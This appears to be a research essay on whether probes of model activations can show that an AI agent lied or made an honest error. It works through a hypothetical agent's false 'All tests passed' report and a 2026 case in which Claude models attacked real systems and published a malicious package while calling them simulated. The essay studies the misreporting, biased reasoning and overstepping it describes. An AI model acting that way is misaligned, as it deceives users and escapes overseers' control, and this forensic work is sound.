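Most of the disagreement was therefore poor evidence of lying, because a model must hold a view to contradict it, and a probe score near 0.5 indicates no view. The probe also had an advantage because it had learned from many labeled answers, while the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on labeled answers, it beat the probe on two of the three question sets. The probe relied partly on information that the model had not used in answering before that training.

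In the billing case, a score of 0.55 would fall in this middle ground. It suggests that the agent had no settled view of the tests and reported success anyway, though a developer might call it a belief reading because it is above 0.5. The agent had no basis for its unqualified report, which is still not a lie, but the developer could have done something about it. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline to answer where it had been guessing, and it then declined 82% of new guesses. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones. The first method also made the model decline 29.5% of the questions that it had been answering correctly. Even so, a developer has less excuse for an agent that bluffs than for one that has learned a wrong fact.

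### Beliefs that come from training or from a role

Training can also give a model a false belief, or something like one. Cooney and colleagues use the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other color. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the sentence by reflex, with no internal sense of asserting something false.

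A truth probe may not distinguish a false claim that a model learned in training from one made in its prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as fact, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They also gave the unmodified model a persuasive prompt making the same claim. In both cases, a standard truth probe scored the false statement as true and the correct one as false, except for the most absurd claims.

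When the researchers told the two models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim, the fine-tuned model usually maintained the claim and the prompted model often gave it up. So the same belief reading can come from a conviction that survives debate or from a supposition that the model drops when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues had more success with a stricter probe. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate false claims from true ones. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's original training data ended. They add that even a successful separation doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the false claims, since a probe could be picking up quirks of the invented documents.

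The most recent work makes it easier to give a model false beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single small model on documents about thousands of invented facts so that it would accept any new fact in a marked part of its prompt. They examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they point toward. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. However, the trained model gave up these facts more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact each.

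Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for treating a fact as true without naming the prompt as its source. This reward was close to their measure of belief, and they warn that training against such a measure makes it harder to trust. The same caution applies when a developer defends its agent with readings that it trained the agent against.

A model can also change what it represents as true during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions to find a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They chose a direction that still worked when the prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite. Then they replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras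 and ends up describing itself as a god. Its representations of basic science stayed stable, but its representations of the conversation's topic flipped, so that factual answers now fell on the non-factual side of the direction.

In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the model's representations of what was true switched with the side it was speaking for. A clearly labeled science fiction story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and had not changed what it knew. Cooney and colleagues are less certain that this is role-play and allow that such a prompt can make a model sincerely adopt a false belief. Their disagreement may be partly about what to call the same state. Either way, a lie detector's probe picks up what the role would treat as true.

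The billing agent spent its session acting as an engineer finishing a job, and it may have said many times that its fix worked before it wrote the report. Lampinen and colleagues did not study coding sessions, but their results make it plausible that the model's representation of "the tests passed" could shift toward true over such a session. The effect they found was stronger in larger models. If the developer's instructions set the role, for instance by telling the agent to sound confident that the work is done, interpreting the false report as a sincere belief excuses the agent but puts the blame on those instructions.

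A sincere model can also behave harmfully. Haralambiev (2026) found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes almost never flagged models that rationalized their harmful behavior.

### Misleading with true statements

A model can also deceive with a true statement, even when a probe correctly reads that the model believes it. Suppose the two failures were in the invoice tests, and the agent had written only "The rounding tests all pass." A truth probe should score that sentence as true, but the customer would still conclude that the software was ready.

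*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) measured how truth probes handle statements that mislead without being false. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a misleading one. Asked what industry the chipmaker Broadcom operates in, a model could choose semiconductors, energy, or "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs." Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67, and Mistral 7B for 22, which is no better than chance.

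Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements and ran the probes on all three kinds of answer. One version of each probe was trained on the bare statements, and the other on each statement as a reply to a question. The table gives the share of answers that each probe scored as false.

| Model | Probe trained and tested on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
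| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and reply | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and reply | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Question and reply | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes that saw bare statements let through roughly half of the misleading answers, and they caught lies significantly more often on all three models. Showing the probes a question and reply closed much of the gap. (Mistral's probes were poor in general, with only 61% to 66% accuracy on ordinary true and false statements, so its last row deserves little weight.)

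Oddly, the first version flagged many of these answers, even though a bare remark about LEDs misleads nobody until someone asks a question. The probes may have been reacting to something else, such as how obscure the statements were. The models were also small and were choosing from a prepared list on instruction, which Berger concedes may be role-play rather than real deception. Even so, a probe reading indicating that the model believed its statement can rebut a charge of lying, but not a charge of misleading.

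### Asking again without the pressure

An investigator can check a reading of a model's belief by asking the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this in more than 1,500 test cases. Each pairs a prompt that gives the model a motive to say something false, such as a request to draft a press statement, with neutral questions about the same fact. The model answers the direct neutral question three times, and for yes/no facts it also answers two indirect ones. If the answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. If they disagree, it records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

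An honest error would produce the same wrong answer whether or not the model was under pressure. Ren and colleagues list ten models from early 2025, which lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. The automated scoring agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases, which is accurate enough to compare models but leaves real doubt about the score for any single statement.

The neutral question must not change the belief it is meant to reveal, so Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence. Cooney and colleagues recommend similar care in a related check, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. "The answer is" probably doesn't change the belief, but an opening that contains part of the answer might.

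In the billing case, the two failures appeared in the session. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that MASK asks no neutral question in cases like this, because the model already has the facts in front of it. Following that approach would settle the matter in the customer's favor. But the developer argues that the agent overlooked the failures, and a neutral question can test that.

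The developer could restore the saved session to the point just before the report and, instead of having the same model write the report, ask it "How many of the 48 tests failed?" in 20 separate runs. If the model answers "none" 18 times, that is good evidence of an honest error. If the answers vary widely, the model probably had no settled view. If it answers "two" 19 times, the information was available to it, and the developer would need to explain how the report could still be an honest error. An outside investigator with the same model and the saved session could repeat the test without access to the activations.

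The developer could reply that the question itself prompted the model to reread the log, and that could well be true. Indirect questions such as "Is this ready to release?" or "What work remains?" partly avoid this problem because they don't mention failures. A model that brings up the two tests without being asked about them had very likely registered them already.

The check can also err in the other direction and miss a lie, because it assumes that the pressure caused the lie and that removing the pressure removes the motive. A model with a lasting reason to conceal something would give the same false answer to a neutral question. The organisms in the previous section did this when asked directly about their hidden behavior.

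For that reason, it helps to look at what the model does as well as what it says. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used an implanted fact in related work, for instance by asking it to write the code for a smart oven. The billing agent's log may already contain similar evidence. If, after the run, the agent opened the file behind one of the failing tests or left that test out of the next run, it had registered the failure by then, though it could have lost track of it later. If it went straight on to steps that made sense only if the tests had passed, its actions fit the interpretation that it believed they had.

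A more invasive check would be to disable the parts of the model that lying depends on. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to give false answers to questions it normally got right. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced its false answers to about its ordinary error rate. In principle, a developer could rerun the billing session with such heads switched off. The agent should then tell the truth if it had been lying, and repeat its claim if it had made an honest error. But Huan and colleagues found these heads using explicit instructions to lie, and an agent that lies without instructions may rely on others.

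### How the model came to believe it

If the agent says "none" when asked neutrally, its later steps assume a clean run, and the falsehood persists with the heads switched off, then the belief reading holds and the agent made an honest error. The dispute then moves from what the model knew to how it came to believe that 48 tests had passed when two had failed.

If a misleading exit code caused the agent's false belief that its work was finished, the customer would be mostly responsible, since the customer's own script produced the code. But the agent might instead hold the belief because its training rewarded reports of success whether or not the work had succeeded, which could have happened without anyone intending it. If human or automated graders seldom opened the logs, a model that sincerely believed its work was finished would have earned the same reward as one that lied about it, and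 a probe would find no internal conflict in the sincere model.

The developer holds most of the evidence on this question. Cooney and colleagues list a model's training, behavior and activations as sources of evidence about what it believes. The developer could also run the saved session on a version of the model from before the last stage of training. If that version reports the two failures and the released one sincerely reports none, the last stage of training probably taught the agent to make this mistake, and other customers have likely received similar reports.

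## How much an exculpatory reading should count

An exculpatory reading lowers the suspicion of a lie only to the extent that honest errors produce such readings more often than lies do. Forensic scientists face the same question when they look for a trace and find none, a result that Thompson and Scurich (2018) call negative forensic evidence in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* They warn that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," which people often use to dismiss such results, can be misleading. A suspect with clean hands probably didn't fire a gun if firing one nearly always leaves residue on the hands, but clean hands mean very little if the residue usually wears off before the police arrive.

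Ordinary people seem able to follow this reasoning. In *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, Thompson, Scurich and colleagues (2017) ran simulated trials in which investigators found no gunshot residue on the defendant. In the first of two experiments, student juries convicted less often when the missing residue was stronger evidence of innocence.

### From a miss rate to the chance of a lie

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of the reading if the model lied, divided by its probability if the model erred honestly. For a non-detection it is

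likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate).

The likelihood ratio for a negative reading is the share of lies the probe misses divided by the share of honest errors on which it doesn't fire. Doctors use the same formula to interpret a negative test result. A ratio of 1 means the reading isn't evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it almost rules out a lie.

The ratio then multiplies the odds that the model lied, meaning the chance of a lie divided by the chance of an honest error:

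odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the billing company thinks a lie and an honest error are equally likely before it hears about any probe, and the developer's probe flags 73.2% of lies and 1% of honest errors. Out of 200 such disputes, 100 would involve lies and 100 honest errors. The probe would miss about 27 of the lies and correctly leave 99 of the errors unflagged. About 21% of the 126 unflagged disputes would therefore involve lies.

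The table repeats the calculation for three measured pairs of rates, starting from even odds and from a 90% chance of a lie. The rates come from Zhang and colleagues' test of a probe on agents' false reports, Cooney and colleagues' corrected result for Apollo's probe, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe on their own model organism.

| Lies tested | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie, from 50% | Chance of a lie, from 90% |
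|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' false reports | 18.9% | 1% | 0.82 | 45% | 88% |
| Role-play scenarios | 73.2% | 1% | 0.27 | 21% | 71% |
| Denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 3% | 0.06 | 6% | 36% |

The lies in the top row are the most like the billing agent's report, and for these, a probe's failure to detect a lie is only weak evidence of honesty. If the evidence against the agent was already strong, the probability that it lied is still more than one in three even when the best probe detects nothing.

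The starting odds must come from all the evidence except the probe, such as the log, the agent's later steps and its record with other customers. The two sides will probably disagree about these odds. A customer who has seen the agent reopen the file behind a failing test might start at a 90% chance of deception, while a developer who knows how often its agent overlooks long output might start at 20%. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on how the probe behaves.

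The calculation also works backward, to show how good a probe must be to support a given conclusion. A 5% chance of a lie corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so

required sensitivity = 1 − (1 − false alarm rate) × (1/19) / (odds before the reading).

Suppose a probe with a 1% false alarm rate finds no sign of deception. For that result to lower the probability of deception to 5%, the probe needs a sensitivity of about 53% if the customer's initial suspicion was 10%, 94.8% if it was 50%, and 99.4% if it was 90%. A mediocre probe can therefore settle a dispute when the customer had little suspicion to begin with. But the developer most needs the defense when the log looks bad, and the sensitivity required then is far higher than anyone has measured on realistic lies.

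This is the practical difference between the two hopes that Cooney and colleagues describe. Their example of the strong hope is a claim, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has some goal. They would support it with a detector's measured miss rate and assumptions about how well that rate carries over to real use. Their best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in their study, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on instructed lies after heavy tuning. At a 1% false alarm rate, that means it catches about 83% of lies, and a negative reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.17. Such a reading would lower the probability of a lie from 50% to 15%, or from 90% to 61%.

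Under the weak hope, a detector only has to add something to a larger body of evidence, and one with a ratio of 0.27 does. Suppose the developer also restores the session, asks the neutral question about failed tests, and gets answers five times as likely after an honest error as after a lie, a ratio of 0.2. If the two results are independent, their combined ratio is 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which lowers the chance of a lie from 50% to about 5%. They may well not be independent, because the probe may also miss lies that the neutral question fails to expose.

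Cooney and colleagues give a good reason to want the strong hope anyway. A single harmful act can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, while evidence that the model also had a bad goal suggests that it will try again. A customer deciding whether to keep using the agent has much the same reason to want to know whether it lied.

### What a belief reading is worth

The parallel formula for a belief reading is

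likelihood ratio = (share of lies that the truth probe scores as true) / (share of honest errors that it scores as true).

Berger's results, described earlier, allow a rough estimate. The truth probe for Llama 3.1 8B that was given each question with its reply scored 16% of lies and 93% of honest answers as true. The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.93, or 0.17, so a "true" reading would lower the probability of a lie from 50% to 15%. Such a reading would therefore be stronger evidence against a lie than a non-detection from the corrected Apollo probe.

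However, Berger's test used honest answers that were true, so its results may not carry over to honest errors. A truth probe that responds partly to the facts, and not only to how the model represents them, will score honest errors as true less often than honest true answers, and the ratio will be closer to 1.

The opposite fault, a probe that tracks whatever the model is about to assert, is worse for the defense. Both shares will then be near 100%, the ratio will be near 1, and the billing agent's score of 0.91 will not be evidence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends applying one fixed probe across honest and deceptive conditions and reporting its results beside those of probes refitted to each condition. A developer that did this with known lies would learn what share of them its truth probe scores as true, which is the numerator of the ratio.

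Both formulas compare a lie with an honest error and omit the possibility that the agent wrote "All tests passed" without representing it as true or false. Suppose the customer starts with a 40% chance of a lie, 30% of an honest error and 30% of indifference. A non-detection from the probe with 73.2% sensitivity is as likely after indifference as after an honest error. It lowers the chance of a lie to 15% and raises the chances of an honest error and of indifference to 42% each, so the agent probably didn't lie, but the developer's claim of an honest error is still more likely wrong than right. A belief reading is stronger evidence of an honest error. If Berger's probe scored half of all indifferent statements as true, which is only a guess, the chances after such a reading would be 13% for a lie, 57% for an honest error and 30% for indifference.

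### Thresholds set for accusations

Developers usually set a high threshold to avoid accusing honest models. That is sensible for flagging lies, but it makes a non-detection weak evidence of innocence. In Cooney and colleagues' study, a judge model graded its confidence that a response was a lie from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted only grades of 8 or more as detections. A response graded 7 would count as a non-detection even though the judge was fairly confident it was a lie.

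How much a non-detection by Zhang and colleagues' probe should count depends heavily on the threshold. The likelihood ratio for a non-detection is 0.82 at a 1% false alarm rate, which makes it very weak evidence of honesty, and 0.44 at 2%. At 5% the probe caught every false report, which gives a ratio of 0, but with only 37 lies in the sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 8% and the ratio about 0.08. A non-detection at that threshold could therefore be strong evidence of honesty, but the probe would also flag more honest sessions, and developers couldn't use it to clear those agents.

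A developer with enough test cases can avoid part of this problem by using the score itself. The billing agent's report scored 0.12, well below the threshold of 0.5. The relevant ratio is the share of known lies that score about 0.12 divided by the share of honest errors that do. If lies tend to score just under the threshold and honest errors near zero, the low score is much better evidence of honest error than the fact that the probe did not fire.

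### False alarms on honest errors

The formula uses the false alarm rate on honest errors, which researchers seldom measure. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on false statements that the model took to be true.

Nyoma compared lies with errors, using a measure of how many competing patterns a model's activations contain. On the small model Phi-3-mini, the measure averaged 0.117 for correct answers, 0.198 for genuine hallucinations and 0.300 for lies. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 0.198, 0.227 and 0.279. The errors fall between the correct answers and the lies on both models, so a threshold set just above the correct answers would flag many honest errors as lies. A threshold between the errors and the lies would have separated them perfectly on Phi-3-mini, but finding it requires examples of honest errors.

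A higher false alarm rate makes a non-detection weaker evidence of honest error, though not always by much. If the probe with 73.2% sensitivity fired on 30% of honest errors instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for a non-detection would rise from 0.27 to 0.38, and the chance of a lie, starting from even odds, from 21% to 28%. If a probe fires on honest errors as often as on lies, the ratio is 1. If it fires on them more often, the ratio exceeds 1, and a non-detection becomes evidence that the model lied. This can happen, as with the *Liars' Bench* probe that usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than false denials of knowledge.

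The sensitivity and the false alarm rate also have to describe the same unit of text. Zhang and colleagues counted a lie as caught if the probe fired anywhere in the session, but they set the false alarm rate per turn, and sessions averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently from turn to turn, then at a 1% rate per turn the probe would fire at least once in about 15% of honest sessions. The ratio for a session in which the probe never fired would then be 0.95 instead of 0.82. False alarms probably cluster in particular sessions, so the true ratio is likely between these two values.

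### Lies like the disputed one

A sensitivity figure is useful only if it was measured on lies like the one in dispute. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of using lie detectors to supervise model training, split its test responses by whether the researchers had added an instruction to deceive. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. But at the threshold in use, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one.

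The likelihood ratio of a non-detection is at least the share of lies that the probe misses. For the larger model's spontaneous lies, that ratio is at least 0.98, so a customer who thought a lie 50% likely before the reading should still think it at least 49% likely. A developer that quoted the probe's almost perfect result on instructed lies would be reporting it accurately but would still mislead the customer, because nobody had told the billing agent to lie.

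Test sets may not even contain the lies that their labels suggest. Apollo-style probes learn from examples labeled by whether the instruction was deceptive, and models don't always obey. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often, on trials where the model has a reason to deceive, that label matches an actual lie:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d_honest is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction and d_deceptive the rate under the deceptive one. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the label is right in 77.5% of cases. A probe could then score well against the labels by detecting the instruction and remain a poor detector of lies. In a control experiment in the same study, probes still separated the two instructions when they read inserted text that made no claim, true or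 false.

Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kind of deception concerns them and use a probe matched to it. In a dispute, that would mean a probe trained and tested on false reports of completed work.

Often nobody has measured the probe's sensitivity to that kind of lie, and Smith and colleagues' doubts about the labels apply to any figure the developer borrows from elsewhere. It is better to average over the plausible miss rates. If the probe's sensitivity is equally likely to be 94% or 18.9%, the average miss rate is about 44%. At a 1% false alarm rate the ratio is also about 0.44, which leaves a 31% chance of a lie from even odds. Averaging the two final percentages in the table would give about 25%, which is too favorable because a non-detection makes it more likely that the probe is the less sensitive one.

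### Several probes on one model

Running several weak probes helps more when their mistakes overlap less. If two probes each have a ratio of 0.27 and their mistakes are independent, the combined ratio is 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07, and the chance of a lie falls from 50% to 7%. If both probes miss exactly the same lies, the chance falls only to 21%, the same as with one probe.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that combines many indicators of whether AI systems are conscious, uses newspapers to illustrate the general problem of partly dependent evidence. Two newspapers that take a story from the same wire-service report give a reader more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers that each did their own reporting.

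Probes on the same model can easily share a source of error. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests of whether a probe was tracking a stand-in for truth, and each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one. The probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, and in several of the training sets the system prompt alone revealed which examples were honest. Two probes trained on such data might both treat an obedient answer as an honest one.

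Even detectors that look different can fail together. In Cooney and colleagues' study, the Apollo-style probe and the detector that asks unrelated questions and never looks at the activations both performed at chance on a Qwen model instructed to conceal the user's gender. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would have counted the same blind spot twice.

The solution is to measure the probes' joint miss rate. Suppose a developer runs two probes on the same 200 known lies and each misses 54. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 15 of the same lies. If the developer finds 40, the joint miss rate is 20%, and two non-detections together have a ratio of about 0.20, only a little better than the 0.27 for one probe.

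Adding probes also adds false alarms. Zhang and colleagues combined probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and flagged a session if any of the three fired. At a 2% false alarm rate, the combination caught 35.9% of its 39 deceptive sessions, while the false-claim probe alone caught 56.8% of its 37. The two sets of sessions overlap heavily, so most of the difference comes from the higher thresholds that three probes need to keep the same false alarm rate.

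### Testing the probe on a known lie

A laboratory that screens blood for a virus includes a sample known to contain it, called a positive control. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the other negative results from the batch, because the test evidently wasn't working. For a deception probe, the equivalent is a known lie by the same model in a similar setting, on which the developer runs the probe at the same layer and tokens with the same threshold. Unless the probe detects that lie, its failure to flag the disputed statement may only mean that it doesn't work on this model or this kind of text.

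Haralambiev's comparison of two hostile models, one that hid its hostility and one that rationalized it, illustrates the value of a control. Both of the study's probes clearly distinguished the lying model from an honest one, so their failure to distinguish the rationalizing model suggests that it was sincere, not just that the probes were broken. The pattern held on a second family of small models.

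A developer could adapt Hollinsworth and colleagues' method for producing known lies. They asked each model a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model toward a different answer, and sampled up to 16 responses to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

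In the billing case, the developer could collect sessions in which some tests failed and the agent, asked neutrally, reported the failures ten times out of ten. It would then add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning that an incomplete job will count against the agent, and run each session repeatedly until the agent had claimed a clean run in some reports and admitted the failures in others. The probe should fire on the false reports but not on the true ones.

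The developer could produce honest errors in the same way, by changing the test script so that it hides the failures and reports success. An agent that then wrote "All tests passed" would be wrong without lying. If the probe fired on 80 of 100 known lies and 10 of 100 of these errors, a non-detection would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22, for lying over honest error. Both rates would come from the model and the kind of statement in question.

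The control can still mislead if the developer produces its known lie by telling the agent to lie, because the probe may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie, as in the experiment with text that made no claim. A control session therefore also needs responses in which the agent told the truth under the same instruction or pressure. The agent's role must also match its role in the disputed session. For the organism that promotes a fictional cloud provider, a control run with paying customers would not have revealed that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe misses nearly all of the same denials to free users.

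Testing the probe on a single known lie is also far from enough. If the probe catches that lie, its sensitivity could still be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. To support the 94.8% sensitivity that the defense requires starting from even odds, the probe would have to catch 57 known lies without missing any. To support the 99.4% required when the customer starts out 90% sure of a lie, it would have to catch 498 in a row.

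## Anthropic's two accounts of its 2026 security incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company presented this as an honest error, saying the models had believed the systems were part of a simulation. On September 9, after a longer investigation, Anthropic took much of this back, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed because they rested only on what Claude said it believed.

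The disputed statement appears in the models' own reasoning, whereas the billing agent's went to a customer. Claude Mythos 5 in particular repeatedly described the internet it had reached as simulated. The question is still whether the model internally represented that as true. If it did, the intrusions look more like accidents.

### An account drawn from the models' reasoning

The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for its fictional target. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious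 package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model attacked an unrelated company and stopped when it recognized the company was real.

Anthropic wrote that the prompt and the open connection had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developer intends.

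This first account relied on the models' chain of thought, not on probes or other readings of their activations. It therefore interpreted what the models had written but offered no internal evidence that cleared them. Some of what they had written already counted against that interpretation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because it did not recognize the certificate authorities securing its connections, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

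Critics soon objected online that a chain of thought leaves out much of what determines a model's actions, and that nobody has a reliable way to establish what a model believes. One critic suspected that current models adopt whatever beliefs let them succeed at a task, and estimated a roughly 80% chance that Claude had rationalized unreasonably in all three incidents. The same critic asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' activations, or had inserted a doubt about the simulation into the reasoning to see whether the attack stopped.

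Another objection concerned the internal readings that Anthropic had not yet made. A model under pressure both to finish its task and to reason acceptably may convince itself that its surroundings are simulated. An accurate probe would then show that the model believed this, but the belief would be a poor excuse for the model's conduct.

The UK's AI Security Institute was more cautious about a separate incident, also involving Mythos 5, in its own tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers were not yet sure in early August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

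### How Anthropic tested the belief

For its September account, Anthropic did much of what the critics had asked for. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model's tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies labeled 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original session, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only three outputs, or 1%, as evidence of a real system. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

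So Mythos 5 was able to recognize the evidence. That alone doesn't show that its stated belief was insincere, because the original model had a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which the copies lacked. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to discount a realistic-looking server, and security exercises commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic had pointed out in July. But a model should discount contrary evidence less as more of it accumulates, and in this session Mythos 5 discounted it more.

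Anthropic showed this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Anthropic took the early answers as a sign that the model had knowingly done something that might be harmful.

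A developer that examined only the moment of publication could therefore have truthfully reported that Mythos 5 gave almost no sign of thinking its target was real. A charge of lying depends on what the model believed when it wrote the disputed sentence, but a charge of recklessness depends at least as much on what it believed earlier, when it made its choice, because it seems to have settled its doubts only afterward.

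The model also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when Anthropic described the follow-up question as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with humans, though it calls the effect modest. The new wording could also have invited more confessional answers, and Anthropic found that the phrasing of questions generally influenced the responses. Either explanation is a problem for any defense that relies on asking the model again without pressure, because a question that seems neutral may still put pressure on the model.

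Some of the answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was possible, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases the model then claimed that its environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or reduced what it was doing. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new evidence. Anthropic notes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

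### Changing the evidence and replaying the session

If the belief in a simulation explained the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcript at two early points, added signs that the environment was real or fake, and let the model continue for five turns. A Claude model simulated the responses to the commands, so the replays touched no real systems.

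When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. In one replay, it noted that the registry looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and proceeded.

This is the strongest evidence against the July account, because it shows that the model's statements about its environment could change a great deal without affecting its actions. If an honest error causes an action, the action should change once the error is corrected. The billing agent, for example, should stop writing "All tests passed" once it notices the failures.

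Another replay experiment partly supports the July account. Anthropic added a line to the latest output stating that the server was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model that did not care whether its victims were real would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have continued as long as it could interpret the evidence as consistent with a simulation, which it did very easily, and does not seem to have been sure that its target was real.

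The model's own preceding turns also made it more likely to continue. In replays of the session, it never stopped unless Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had come in between.

For the billing agent, these results fit indifference to the truth better than a lie or an honest error. Anthropic found two problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. In recklessness, it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. On five occasions, Mythos 5 came across evidence that a system was real and reasoned that its planned next step would succeed whether or not it was. Mythos 5 was not considering a harmful action on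 any of these occasions, so they show at most a general attitude.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic also examined the activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates the activations at one point in the text into a paragraph describing what they represent. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text.

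Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning never raised that possibility. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA description was of a real page that had just loaded. Using the T-lens, Anthropic found that uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

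Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It warns that NLAs can confabulate, fluently describing something the activations don't contain, and that T-lens scores for single words are hard to interpret. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience with them.

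The figures are also hard to convert into a likelihood ratio, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the same signals appear when a model sincerely mistakes a real system for a simulated one, or when it knows the system is real. If NLA descriptions call things real in 19% of cases even when Mythos 5 is working in a sealed exercise, the 44 signals would be no evidence that it knew a system was real. The other 190 actions are no better as evidence of sincerity, because nobody knows how often an NLA misses a model's unstated beliefs.

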